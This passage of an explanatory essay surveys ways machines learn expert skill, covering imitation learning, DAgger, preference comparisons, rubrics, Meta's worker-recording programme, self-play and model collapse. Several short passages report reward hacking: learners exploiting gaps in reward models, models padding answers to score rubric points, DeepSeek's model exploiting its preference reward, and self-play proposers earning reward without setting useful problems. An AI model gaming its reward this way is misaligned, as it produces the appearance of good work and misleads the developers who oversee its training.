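In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014), the economist David Autor applied Polanyi's observation to jobs. To automate a task in the traditional way, a programmer has to write out the steps. People do many tasks without knowing the steps, so those tasks are hard to automate, even when they seem easy. Autor saw two ways around the paradox. Engineers could simplify the surroundings until the task no longer needed judgement, as they do in factories, or have machines learn from examples. He was unsure how far machine learning would go.

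The Brookings commentary says a model cannot learn tacit knowledge until someone puts it into words, and it quotes ChatGPT agreeing. The quote adds little, because a chatbot's account of its own limits mostly reflects what people have written about chatbots. The commentary argues that a model learns only what is in its data, that the data consist of what people have put into words, and that tacit knowledge is what people cannot put into words.

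Its second step is wrong wherever a device records what people do. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) had a person steer a kart in a video game. Their program received the picture on the screen, shrunk to 25 by 19 pixels, and the position of the joystick. Each picture had three colour values per pixel, or 1,425 numbers in all, and the program fitted a weight to each number so that the weighted sum came close to the player's joystick position. No player could have dictated those weights, but the program worked them out from examples, and after enough rounds of training it could drive.

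This reply to the paradox depends on a record of what experts do, and much of that is never recorded. Brookings is right about its own example. The trials it reviewed recorded the features and results of employment programmes but not what a good mentor did in the room, so no machine could learn the mentor's skill from those documents. Rare events also leave too few examples to learn from, even when someone records them all.

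A record can also leave out what the expert was responding to. Suppose an engineer turns a plant's heater down when she hears a certain sound, which happens on some afternoons. The plant logs the heater setting and the time but has no microphone. A system trained only on the log will learn that she tends to turn the heater down in the afternoon, and will then do so on afternoons without the sound. Ten more years of the same log would not fix this.

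### Demonstrations and compounding error

Where a good record of the expert's work exists, the simplest approach is imitation. The expert works as usual, and the machine learns from pairs of situations and actions to predict which action she would take. This requires almost no extra effort from her. The weakness of imitation appears when the machine starts to act by itself.

Say the task has $T = 100$ steps, and the learner disagrees with the expert on a fraction $\varepsilon = 0.01$ of the situations that the expert meets. One would expect about one mistake per run. But Ross and colleagues cite a proof that the extra cost of plain imitation can be as high as

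$$\varepsilon T^2 = 0.01 \times 100^2 = 100,$$

which is a mistake at every step. An average error of 1% is compatible with a learner that always gets the first step wrong and the other 99 right, provided someone puts it in the expert's position each time. When it acts alone, it begins with the mistake. It is then in a situation that the expert never showed it, and nothing in its training prevents it from getting the remaining 99 steps wrong too. That is the worst case. If the learner instead has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step and never finds its way back, it gets about 37 of the 100 steps wrong on average.

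Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The learner first trains on the expert's own runs. It then does the task itself, and the expert states what she would have done in each situation it got into. The developer adds these answers to the collection, retrains the learner on everything, and repeats. The extra cost is now at most about

$$u\,\varepsilon T,$$

where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If a slip costs only the step on which it happens, $u = 1$ and the total is $0.01 \times 100 = 1$ mistake. If the expert would need five steps to put things right, it is 5. Some mistakes can't be put right at all, such as a dropped glass, and then $u$ can be as large as $T$, which takes the total back to 100. The 1% also means something more demanding here, because it refers to the situations the learner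 gets itself into.

In a kart-racing game, the track floats in space, so a bad turn sends the kart over the edge. With plain imitation, more laps from the human player brought no improvement, because the laps were nearly identical and never showed how to recover. With DAgger, which used one lap of about 1,000 examples per round, the kart almost never fell off after 5 rounds and never did after 15. Plain imitation had a similar problem in Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program. The program always jumped well before an obstacle, so it never showed what to do when right up against one, and a learner that had only watched it got stuck there.

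DAgger therefore needs a teacher who is available while the learner trains. She can mark up a recording of each lap afterwards, but every lap depends on the latest version of the learner, so she must come back for every round. Recordings from a retired engineer allow only plain imitation. The teacher's work is also awkward, because she has to say what she would do in trouble she would never have got into, often without the feedback through her hands that her skill relies on.

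Later theory found a smaller difference between imitation and interactive teaching. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) analysed imitation with the logarithmic penalty that language models use in training. If the learner uses the same weights at every step and the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the number of demonstrations needed grows in proportion to the length of the task, rather than to its square as in the older analysis. They proved that interactive teaching has no general advantage under those conditions. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make the copy worse.

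The analysis by Foster and colleagues mainly assumes that the learner can represent exactly what the expert does. The learner without a microphone can't, because the expert is reacting to sounds the learner never receives. They still expect interactive teaching to help often in practice, and they think current theory is too coarse to explain when.

Experiments with language models support this. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) compared agents' runs with expert runs and found that the agents strayed further from them as a task went on. In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to fix software with a version of DAgger. At each turn, either the student or the teacher was randomly chosen to act, with the teacher chosen less often as training progressed. Whichever acted, the teacher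 supplied the action it would have taken. The students solved 27.3% and 29.8% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues. These scores are far below those of the leading models of 2026, but they beat the strongest alternative training method by 3.9 and 3.6 percentage points, and plain imitation by at least as much.

The teacher in that experiment was a larger language model, which could answer at every turn of thousands of runs. No engineer would be willing to do that. So when a learner needs a teacher present, the teacher can be a model if one already has the skill. Otherwise, a person who has the skill must make the corrections.

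### Choosing between two attempts

Some experts can neither explain a task nor perform it in a form a machine could copy, but they can recognise good work. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a method for this case. A simulated robot tries different actions, and a person compares pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A separate neural network learns to predict the person's choices, and the robot then practises to get higher scores from that network.

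The prediction uses the formula given earlier for preference comparisons, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Under this formula, a person is $e^{r_A - r_B}$ times as likely to prefer A as to prefer B, where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are their scores. A clip's score is the sum of the rewards at each moment in it. If people prefer A to B in 90 comparisons out of 100, the odds are 9 to 1 and the scores differ by $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$. If they prefer B to C in 75 out of 100, the odds are 3 to 1 and the scores differ by $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$. The formula then implies odds of 27 to 1, or 96%, that a person prefers A to C, even though nobody has compared the two, so a few judgements can cover many outputs. The formula also assumes that everything lies on one scale, so it can't represent people who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

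A person's choice between two options gives a machine very little information. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) note in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* that such a comparison can provide at most 1 bit, enough to settle a question with two equally likely answers. Picking out one aim from 1,024 equally likely candidates therefore takes at least 10 comparisons. If the machine was already 90% sure of the answer, it gains no more than 0.47 bits on average. A written demonstration of 500 tokens carries 1,000 bits if the model had given each token a 25% chance, or 2 bits per token, although many of those bits only determine the wording.

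In one experiment by Christiano and colleagues, people made 700 comparisons for each robot task, which takes 35 to 58 minutes at 3 to 5 seconds each. Even with "equally good" allowed as an answer, 700 comparisons carry at most about 1,100 bits, the equivalent of 140 characters of plain text. Yet between fifteen minutes and five hours of such feedback was enough for most of the tasks they tried, and a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, which nobody knew how to specify in code, from about an hour of it. People saw less than 1% of what the robot did. It could learn from so little feedback because it needed the answers only to work out what to aim at, and it learned how to move by practising. This is a second reply to the paradox, because the teacher did not need to have the skill.

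*Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems* (2023) points out that a comparison contains less information than a numerical rating, but cites several findings that people make comparisons more easily and more accurately. Comparisons can still be difficult when the options are too similar. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a car that asks whether its owner would rather merge at 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour.

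Bıyık and colleagues also cite evidence that people want a self-driving car to drive more timidly than they do. Recordings of their own driving would therefore teach the car the wrong style, but asking them to choose between examples would reveal the style they want. The researchers recommend starting with demonstrations, which give a rough idea of what someone wants, and then using comparisons to refine it. They proved that this order is more efficient under their assumptions. They also derived a point at which the robot should stop asking because the next answer is worth less than the effort of giving it.

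The network that predicts people's choices can be badly wrong about outputs unlike any they have compared, and a learner trained to raise its scores from that network will drift towards outputs the network scores too highly. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting new comparisons during training prevented this. Here too, old answers are a poor substitute for new feedback from people who can see what the learner is doing now.

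### Marking schemes

A rubric asks more of the expert than a comparison and gets more back. Suppose an operator asks what to do about the jamming labeller, and the engineer writes these criteria:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Suggests checking the heater with a second thermometer | +5 |
| Suggests lowering the temperature a few degrees at a time | +3 |
| Asks at what time of day the jams happen | +2 |
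| Recommends a setting outside the glue's working range | −6 |

An answer can score at most 10. One that makes both suggestions but asks nothing scores 8, or 80%. Another that does all three good things but recommends a dangerous setting scores $10 - 6 = 4$, or 40%. These scores provide more information for training than a verdict that the first answer is better, because they depend on particular merits and faults. But an answer that only advises the operator to fetch the engineer scores 0, because the engineer didn't think of that advice when she wrote the list, even though it may be the best advice on a bad day.

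HealthBench, which Arora and colleagues at OpenAI released in 2025, applies the same idea to medical advice. It has 5,000 conversations. According to *Medmarks* (2026), 262 physicians from 60 countries and 26 specialties wrote a separate rubric for each conversation, producing 48,562 distinct criteria, or nearly 10 per conversation and about 185 per physician. The criteria cover accuracy, completeness, communication, awareness of context and following instructions, and a model grades the responses against them. A language model wrote most of the conversations from types of situation that physicians had listed. Others came from physicians' attempts to make models fail, or from common health searches.

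HealthBench has two subsets. One has 3,671 examples marked on 34 standard criteria for critical behaviour, such as sending an emergency to hospital. Several physicians had agreed on these criteria, so a score does not rest on one doctor's opinion. The other has 1,000 difficult examples, on which the leading models at the time scored below 32%. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that average scores on HealthBench had doubled within a year, but worst-case results were a third lower than the average. Models were still unreliable in emergencies and at asking for missing information.

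HealthBench is a test, but a developer can use rubrics of the same form as a reward in training. Writing them brings back some of Feigenbaum's bottleneck, since physicians must again put their knowledge into words. Their job is easier than that of MYCIN's doctors because each criterion has to fit only one conversation and can be as loose as "explains the risk clearly", which the language model acting as judge can interpret. If the judge misreads a criterion, though, the error affects thousands of marks that no physician will check. The model being trained may also learn that long answers that mention everything score the most points.

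### Recording people at work

All of these methods take up the expert's time. In 2026, Meta tried to avoid that by recording its own US staff as they worked. The Decoder's *Meta tracks US employees' clicks and keystrokes to train AI agents*, citing internal memos seen by Reuters, described a tool that captured mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional screenshots on work-related apps and websites. Meta called it the Model Capability Initiative.

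Meta's stated purpose in tracking its workers' keystrokes was to build agents that can do office tasks on a computer. *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (Toohey, 2026) quotes a Meta statement from the BBC, which said that "our models need real examples of how people actually use [computers]". An internal announcement said models were still bad at using dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts. This knowledge is a sensible target because everyone in an office has it but hardly anyone writes it down, so a developer who wants a record of it has to make one. Meta promised not to use the data for performance reviews or any other purpose.

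Staff objected almost at once. Entrepreneur's *Meta Moves Forward With Its Controversial Plan to Track Employees* lists complaints about privacy, drained laptop batteries, heavy internet use at home and having no control over when the software recorded them. Some employees feared they were training their replacements. Meta cut 10% of its workforce, about 8,000 people, in May, and its chief technology officer had announced that agents would eventually do most of the work. In June, Meta let people pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or apply for an exemption.

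That did not satisfy the objectors, and the petition against the programme eventually passed 1,800 signatures, according to Mathur's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). Then a Meta engineer discovered that people across the company could access the collected data, including private conversations. TechSpot's *Meta hits pause on AI training project after employee data became visible* (2026) reported in June that Meta had halted the programme. Meta called this a suspension and indicated that taking part would be optional if the programme returned.

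By mid-September, Meta had not explained how it used the recordings or whether it had trained any model on them, so the episode provides no evidence about how well this kind of recording works. One can guess at some limits. A log of clicks shows which menu someone opened but seldom why. It also contains people's recoveries from their own mistakes, which is helpful, but none from the mistakes an agent would make. The episode does show a problem that the kart experiments did not have. The people being recorded had a stake in whether the machine learned, and many did not want to teach it. Developers can instead pay outside experts who have agreed to be recorded.

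### Matching the method to the knowledge

If a computer can check the result, a machine may be able to learn a task by trial and need few lessons of any kind. Otherwise the choice depends mostly on what the expert is able to do with her knowledge:

| What the expert can do | Method to try | What it requires | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| State it when asked | Interview her and put the notes in the system's input | A few hours, and someone who asks good questions | The notes go out of date |
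| Notice when it is missing | Show her the system's answers and add what she objects to | Repeated reviews of real cases | Nobody reviews the rare case |
| Do it, but not explain it | Record demonstrations, then correct the learner's own attempts | Sensors that pick up what she responds to, and her presence during training | The learner copies the wrong cue, or cannot recover from a mistake |
| Recognise it, but not do it | Ask for comparisons | Hundreds or thousands of quick judgements | The learner exploits gaps in the predicted score |
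| Break a good result into parts | Have her write a rubric | Careful writing for each type of case | The learner earns points without doing good work |

The methods in the first two rows are mostly the best ones for local context, whatever method is used for the skill itself, because a note is easier to correct than a model's weights. Comparisons are usually better for conveying people's wishes, because what someone does can differ from what she would like done, as with the timid car.

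Timing can rule out the best method. An expert can make recordings and notes before any capable system exists, but she can only correct a learner that is already good enough to attempt the job. If the engineer retires next spring and the plant has no such system by then, she won't be able to correct one. The plant could partly make up for this by recording more than her good days. For example, it could have her deliberately start with the glue too cold or the labels already crooked, and record how she gets the machine running again.

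## When a machine can learn without human teachers

A machine that learns from its own attempts needs nobody to show it the task, and it can end up better than any expert. This has worked very well in some fields and hardly at all in others. Four conditions explain most of the difference, and anyone who knows a field can check them:

- Trials are cheap. The learner can fail thousands or millions of times without hurting anyone, breaking anything expensive or taking years over it.
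- Success can be scored. A rule, a program or a measuring instrument gives each attempt a result, so no expert has to judge it.
- The score tracks what matters. People would be glad of the attempts that score well.
- The learner succeeds often enough to start. If every attempt fails, all the scores are the same and the learner has nothing to go on.

The labelling machine at the bottling plant meets most of these conditions. If the plant has bottles to spare, a controller can try different heater settings while a counter logs the jams. Most settings within the glue's working range usually work, so the controller would have plenty of successes. The score is the weak point, because a setting that never causes a jam might still hold the labels so loosely that they slide off in customers' fridges three weeks later, which a jam counter would miss.

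### From human games to self-play

Board games meet all four conditions, and the AI laboratory DeepMind used them to build three programs that needed less and less from people.

AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016, first learned to predict the moves of strong human players from about 30 million positions, and then improved by playing against versions of itself. Earlier programmers had failed at Go because nobody could write down good rules of thumb for it. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) explains that the knowledge had to come from databases of games or from self-play. In 2017, AlphaGo Zero used self-play alone. It started with random moves, and after three days it won 100 games to none against the version that had beaten Lee.

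AlphaGo Zero still made use of a peculiarity of Go, which is that a position means the same thing when someone rotates or reflects the board. AlphaZero did without this, so that the same program could also learn chess and shogi (Japanese chess). Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe a loop with four steps:

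1. The network takes in a position and puts out a probability $p$ for each move and an estimate $v$ of the final result, where −1 is a loss, 0 a draw and +1 a win.
2. Before choosing a move, the program simulates many continuations. It favours moves that look promising to the network and moves it has seldom tried. The share of simulations that went to each move gives a new set of probabilities, $\pi$.
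3. The program picks moves for both sides according to $\pi$ until the game ends, and the rules determine the actual result, $z$.
4. An algorithm adjusts the network's weights to bring $v$ closer to $z$ and $p$ closer to $\pi$. The next games use the new weights.

The penalty that the algorithm reduces is

$$(z-v)^2-\pi^{\top}\log p,$$

plus a small term that discourages large weights. Suppose the network gave a move a 10% chance, the simulations settled on 40%, and the player who made it lost after the network had estimated +0.2. The adjustment raises the 10% towards 40%, and the bad estimate costs $(-1-0.2)^2=1.44$.

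The simulations replace a human teacher here. They look further ahead than the network does on its own, so they usually produce better moves for it to copy. Self-play also ensures early successes, because when two copies of the same network play Go, one of them wins, even if both play at random. A beginner who only played Lee Sedol would lose every game and could not tell which of their moves were better.

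AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training. It passed Elmo, a champion shogi program, in under two hours, and the AlphaGo version that beat Lee in eight. Those hours were expensive, because 5,000 of Google's specialised chips were generating games throughout, so four hours of chess took more than two years of chip time. Silver and colleagues then played matches of 100 games at one minute per move:

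| Game | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero after three days' training | 60 | – | 40 |

Stockfish's handcrafted rules for judging a position contain decades of advice from grandmasters. AlphaZero had none of this advice, yet during training it found and frequently played each of the 12 openings most popular with human players. People designed its network and search and gave it the rules of chess, which provided a perfect simulator and a perfect way to score games, but they didn't have to teach it how to play.

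### Language models with an automatic marker

Mathematics problems and programming exercises don't provide an opponent of equal strength, so a learner that starts from nothing would almost never solve any. A network with random weights, choosing among 100,000 tokens, would produce a particular ten-token answer about once in $10^{50}$ attempts. Developers of language models avoid this problem by starting from a base model, which has already learned from human writing.

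The Chinese developer DeepSeek showed in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) how far a base model could get without demonstrations. The experimental model DeepSeek-R1-Zero wrote 16 answers to each question. A program gave an answer credit if the final number matched the known one or the code passed a set of tests. It gave further credit for putting the reasoning between the right markers, but nobody graded the reasoning itself.

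The training algorithm compares each answer with the others to the same question. An answer with reward $r_i$ gets the advantage

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

and the algorithm makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If 4 of the 16 answers are right and only correctness counts, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the question teaches the model nothing.

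DeepSeek's model produced 5.3 million answers to roughly 208,000 different questions over 10,400 training steps, with 32 questions in each step. Its score on AIME 2024, a hard American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and to 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common of several answers. The average human competitor scored much lower. The model's answers also grew longer during training, and it began to recheck its work and try other approaches, although nobody had shown it how to do this at this stage.

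The resulting model was excellent at solving problems, but its answers were unpleasant to read because it sometimes mixed English and Chinese in the same answer. For the released model, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek added thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning, 66,000 preference comparisons judged by an earlier DeepSeek model, and 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe. DeepSeek applied the reward from those preferences only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps, because with more steps the model learned to exploit it. For the same reason, DeepSeek did not use learned reward models for the reasoning tasks.

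R1-Zero still depended heavily on people. They had written the text that its base model was trained on, and DeepSeek's staff had chosen the reward rules and the answer format. Somebody also had to provide questions with known answers or tests, though *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) lists the source of the training problems as unknown.

### Problems that the model sets itself

A model can also write its own problems, so the developer doesn't need human-written ones. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) used a single language model to both propose and solve tasks, and used the programming language Python to check them. Each task consists of a program, an input and an output, and the solver must work out one of the three from the other two. For example, the proposer writes a program and an input, Python runs the program on that input to get the output, and the solver has to predict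 the output without running anything.

The proposer needs a reward that favors useful tasks. Zhao and colleagues had the solver try each task several times and set the proposer's reward to $1-s$, where $s$ is the solver's success rate, or to zero if the solver always succeeded or always failed. A task that the solver gets right in 2 of 8 tries gives a reward of 0.75, and one that it gets right in 7 of 8 gives 0.125, so the proposer is rewarded most for tasks that the solver can only just manage. The process started from one trivial program, which returns its input unchanged.

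The best version, built on a 7-billion-weight model that already specialised in code, improved from 40.2 to 50.4 on an average of coding and mathematics tests. The strongest competing model of the same size, trained on 57,000 human-curated problems, scored 48.6. That comparison slightly favours self-play, because the competitor started from the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, from which self-play reached only about 46.8. Human problems also did slightly better with a Llama model, at 20.5 against 19.2. But among models that started from the code specialist, self-play scored much higher than training on human problems. Overall, self-made problems were about as good as human ones, though the best mathematics scores came from models trained on human mathematics problems.

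Larger models gained more from the method. The averages rose by 5.7 points with 3 billion weights, 10.2 with 7 billion and 13.2 with 14 billion.

Later work applied self-play to more practical tasks. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025), one model plants bugs in real software and then repairs them. Its failed repairs become new, harder bugs. This worked better than practising on a fixed set of bugs from earlier rounds, presumably because the bugs got harder as the model improved. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) applies the idea to optimisation, the mathematics of problems such as scheduling deliveries. The model describes a problem in words, equations and code, and an existing optimisation program replaces human annotators.

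These loops often stop working early. One explanation, from *R-Diverse* (2026), is that the new problems look different but exercise the same skill, or that the proposer returns to kinds of problem from earlier rounds. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) cites research that attributes the failure to proposers that learned to earn their reward without setting useful problems. According to the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), the loops normally collapse unless developers control which data enter the training set and tie the reward to something outside the model. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) recommends enlarging the model as it learns and bringing in outside material and new sources of tasks.

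*J-Zero* (2026) has the best record of avoiding a plateau. Two earlier systems, R-Zero and G-Zero, peaked in their second round and declined. J-Zero adds a judge that trains alongside the proposer and the solver, and it kept improving through its tenth and last round. It gained 9.47 points over its base model on tasks with checkable answers and 11.23 on tasks without them. The second gain is more surprising, but it can be no more reliable than the judge that scores those tasks.

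Some successors to the bug-planting system use teachers again. *SWE-growth* (2026) finds tasks on which a teacher model does better than the student and trains the student on the teacher's solutions. It also describes a rival, Anchored Self-Play, that uses trusted reference examples to keep the invented bugs similar to real ones. A developer can evidently make a lot of progress without human-written problems, but even good self-play systems seem to benefit from occasional real examples.

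People's contribution to these systems shrank in some respects and stayed the same in others:

| System | Starting point | Human examples used in training for the task | Source of problems | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | Random weights | About 30 million positions | The game | The rules |
| AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero | Random weights | None | The game | The rules |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Base model | None | About 208,000 questions of unknown origin | Known answers and software tests |
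| Absolute Zero | Base model | None | The model, from one trivial program | Python |
| Self-play SWE-RL | Language model | None | The model, working in real repositories | Running the software |

Before this training began, the language models in the lower rows had already learned from a vast amount of human work, including worked solutions to many similar problems, while AlphaZero had no prior training.

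### The case for learning from experience

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, think that most AI systems will come to learn from their own experience. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, they argue that copying people can make a machine competent at many things but probably not better than people at the most important ones. They write that in mathematics, programming and science, developers have already used most of the human data that could improve a strong system, or soon will. Human data also can't include theorems and inventions that nobody has thought of yet. A system's own experience gets richer as the system improves.

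AlphaProof, a DeepMind program, performed at medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad. It began with around 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated 100 million more by working with software that checks proofs.

Silver and Sutton also object to the usual practice of having experts rate a machine's answers without seeing the results of using them. An expert who rates a cake recipe without baking it will mark down a recipe that is better than she realises, so a machine that learns from her ratings can't learn to produce recipes whose merits she doesn't recognise. They prefer rewards based on consequences, such as a report from somebody who ate the cake. The eater is still a human teacher, but she only has to know whether she liked it. They expect plenty of such rewards to be available, and their examples include profit, error rates, exam results and energy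 use.

Silver and Sutton think a machine that only imitates today's experts would be stuck with their mistakes. A machine trained to reason like the experts of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits, and one trained on the experts of 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People moved on from each view by testing it against the world. This is a good argument against relying on imitation for ever, but it doesn't show that a machine can do without imitation at the beginning, when AlphaProof still used it.

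Silver has since left DeepMind to pursue the idea at Ineffable Intelligence, a London start-up founded in November 2025, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*. By April 2026, it had raised $1.1 billion and reached a valuation of $5.1 billion without an established product, as Exame's *Quem é David Silver* (2026) reported. In September, Kahn (2026) reported in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* that it had hired senior people from DeepMind and elsewhere. Silver wants to build a "superlearner" that discovers general knowledge for itself without depending on large collections of human data. The plan relies on world models, internal simulations that a system uses to predict the consequences of its actions, and on learning that continues for months or years.

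Under this plan, a system that acts in the world has to learn its own simulator, and errors in the simulator will mislead it. AlphaZero didn't have this problem because the rules of chess gave it an exact simulator. On Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast page about Sutton's new company, he and his co-founder argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so a system must keep correcting its approximations. A system that began with no human knowledge would also rarely succeed at first. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that the game-playing programs never moved from simulations to open-ended problems, and that human data gave later systems their breadth.

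### Fields without a quick or reliable score

Most jobs are harder than chess for a machine to learn without human teachers. *Query-Conditioned Test-Time Self-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that language tasks often have neither a well-defined environment nor a reliable automatic check. Developers can use a rubric instead, but the learner may then exploit weaknesses in the grading.

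A field can also have a good score that arrives too slowly. Silver and Sutton imagine a health assistant that learns from its users' resting heart rates, among other things. If each piece of advice took three months to affect a heart rate, the 5.3 million attempts that R1-Zero needed would take 1.3 million person-years. A million users could provide them in sixteen months, if they all put up with the poor advice that trial and error involves. A system that began with medical textbooks would need far fewer attempts, but it would be relying on human knowledge again. Other decisions, such as a firm changing its strategy or a city moving its port, can be tried only once.

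Scores that arrive quickly are often misleading. A language tutor, for example, can raise each term's exam results by drilling pupils on old papers, even if they still can't order lunch in Spanish. Silver and Sutton propose letting users say how satisfied they are, and adjusting the combination of signals the system maximises until it suits them. This feedback would probably reveal that the Spanish lessons were useless, but it is less likely to reveal harm that users never notice. It also means that people still supply the system's aims after they have stopped teaching it skills.

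### Whether the training adds abilities

There is a dispute about how much reinforcement learning teaches a language model even where checking is easy. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that it mostly makes the model more reliable at things the base model could already do. (Several of the same researchers also worked on *Absolute Zero*.)

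They used a measure called pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of $k$ attempts is right. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will almost always fail on a single attempt, but over 256 attempts its chance of at least one success is $1-0.99^{256}$, or 92%. Comparing models at a large $k$ therefore shows which problems they can solve, even if only rarely.

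As expected, models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems than their base models when given one attempt at each, but the base models solved more when given many attempts. This held in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised the single-attempt score on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered the score with 256 attempts. Training seems to have made the models favor approaches that usually worked over unusual ones that occasionally solved harder problems.

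To check that the base models weren't just guessing, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems in an easier test set. The base model had solved 25 of these problems, and for 24 of them at least one attempt had reasoned correctly. They also tested a model that had learned by imitating a stronger model's solutions. It solved more problems than its base model at every $k$, so imitation had given it new abilities.

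If this holds generally, people's writing sets the limit on what such models can do, and trial and error only helps them reach it. Reliability still matters a lot, because code that works once in a hundred tries is no use to anyone who can't tell which try worked. The result can't hold for all reinforcement learning, since AlphaZero began with random moves. Yue and colleagues suggest that current methods explore too little of the enormous space of possible texts, and leave open whether much more training would change the outcome.

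In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue that reinforcement learning ignores the problems a model most needs to learn from, which are those just beyond its reach. The model fails every attempt at them, so every advantage is zero and the algorithm has nothing to learn from. To fix this, the researchers first gave the model 256 attempts at each problem to find the ones it could barely solve or just failed to solve. A teacher model then supplied worked solutions to 20 of these, and ordinary reinforcement learning followed. The researchers repeated this for three rounds.

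On average across five models, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points over the base models. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points, which agrees with Yue and colleagues. The larger figure calls for some caution because two of the three tests were AIME exams, whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. For such a problem, 256 random guesses would include the right answer 23% of the time.

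Cai and colleagues show that the limit can move, but they used a little help from a teacher to move it. They also cite more optimistic studies, including one in which longer and carefully controlled reinforcement learning extended what a model could do. None of the models that Yue or Cai tested was close to the largest of its day, so their results are weak evidence of where the limit lies for the leading laboratories' much bigger training runs.

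The dispute matters most for fields that people have written little about. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that rewards are especially rare when a domain or style of reasoning is new to a model. A base model has been trained on thousands of solved algebra problems, but perhaps on nothing useful about tuning a labelling machine. For a task like that, a few good demonstrations could determine whether the model improves by itself or never gets started.

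### Training on machine-made text

As the supply of new human text shrinks, developers might use models to write training text for other models. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Shumailov and colleagues trained a model on text from an earlier model, then another on text from that one, and so on. As *Anchored or Drifting* (2026) summarises the result, the rare parts of the original data disappeared and the models drifted towards a degraded version of it. Shumailov and colleagues called this model collapse.

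When each model learns only from text written by the previous one, rare words can disappear through bad luck in sampling alone. Suppose a word makes up one in 10,000 words of the original text, and the model writes 10,000 words for its successor. The chance that the word never appears is $(1-0.0001)^{10000}$, or about 37%. The successor then can't learn the word, and neither can any later model. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) proved for simple statistical models that the time until a word vanishes is roughly proportional to how often it occurred in the original text.

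Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, found that collapse depends on throwing the original data away. They trained sequences of small language models on short children's stories. When each model's output replaced the previous data, the error on test stories rose from one generation to the next. When they added the output to all the earlier data, the error stayed level or fell. Equally large collections of purely machine-made stories still made the models worse, though more slowly, so the amount of data alone doesn't explain the difference.

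They also worked out the mathematics for a simple linear model. Count the error of the first model, which arises from noise in the original data, as 1. If new data replace old, each generation adds another 1, and the error after $n$ generations is $n$. If the data accumulate, the fresh noise makes up a smaller and smaller part of the collection, and the error stays below

$$1+\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{9}+\frac{1}{16}+\dots=\frac{\pi^2}{6}\approx1.64.$$

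After ten generations, that is 10 against about 1.55.

These models were small, with at most 125 million weights, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "original" stories. The method also worked less well on pictures of faces, where the error still rose slowly and details such as glasses disappeared.

Later research has mostly supported the milder view. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) reports that in numerous studies, keeping the original data prevented collapse. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) describes theoretical work that found training remains stable if a non-negligible share of the data is real. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) describes analyses that found the severe results depend on strong assumptions and the effects are milder in more realistic training. Sutton disagrees with the whole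 approach and calls synthetic data "a big mistake", because he wants systems to learn directly from the world.

Checking the text also affects whether a model improves by training on it. R1-Zero learned from 5.3 million pieces of its own writing and got much better because the reward identified which ones were right. This check added information that the model did not have. Shumailov's models had no such check and got worse, as self-play systems with a poor check also tend to do.

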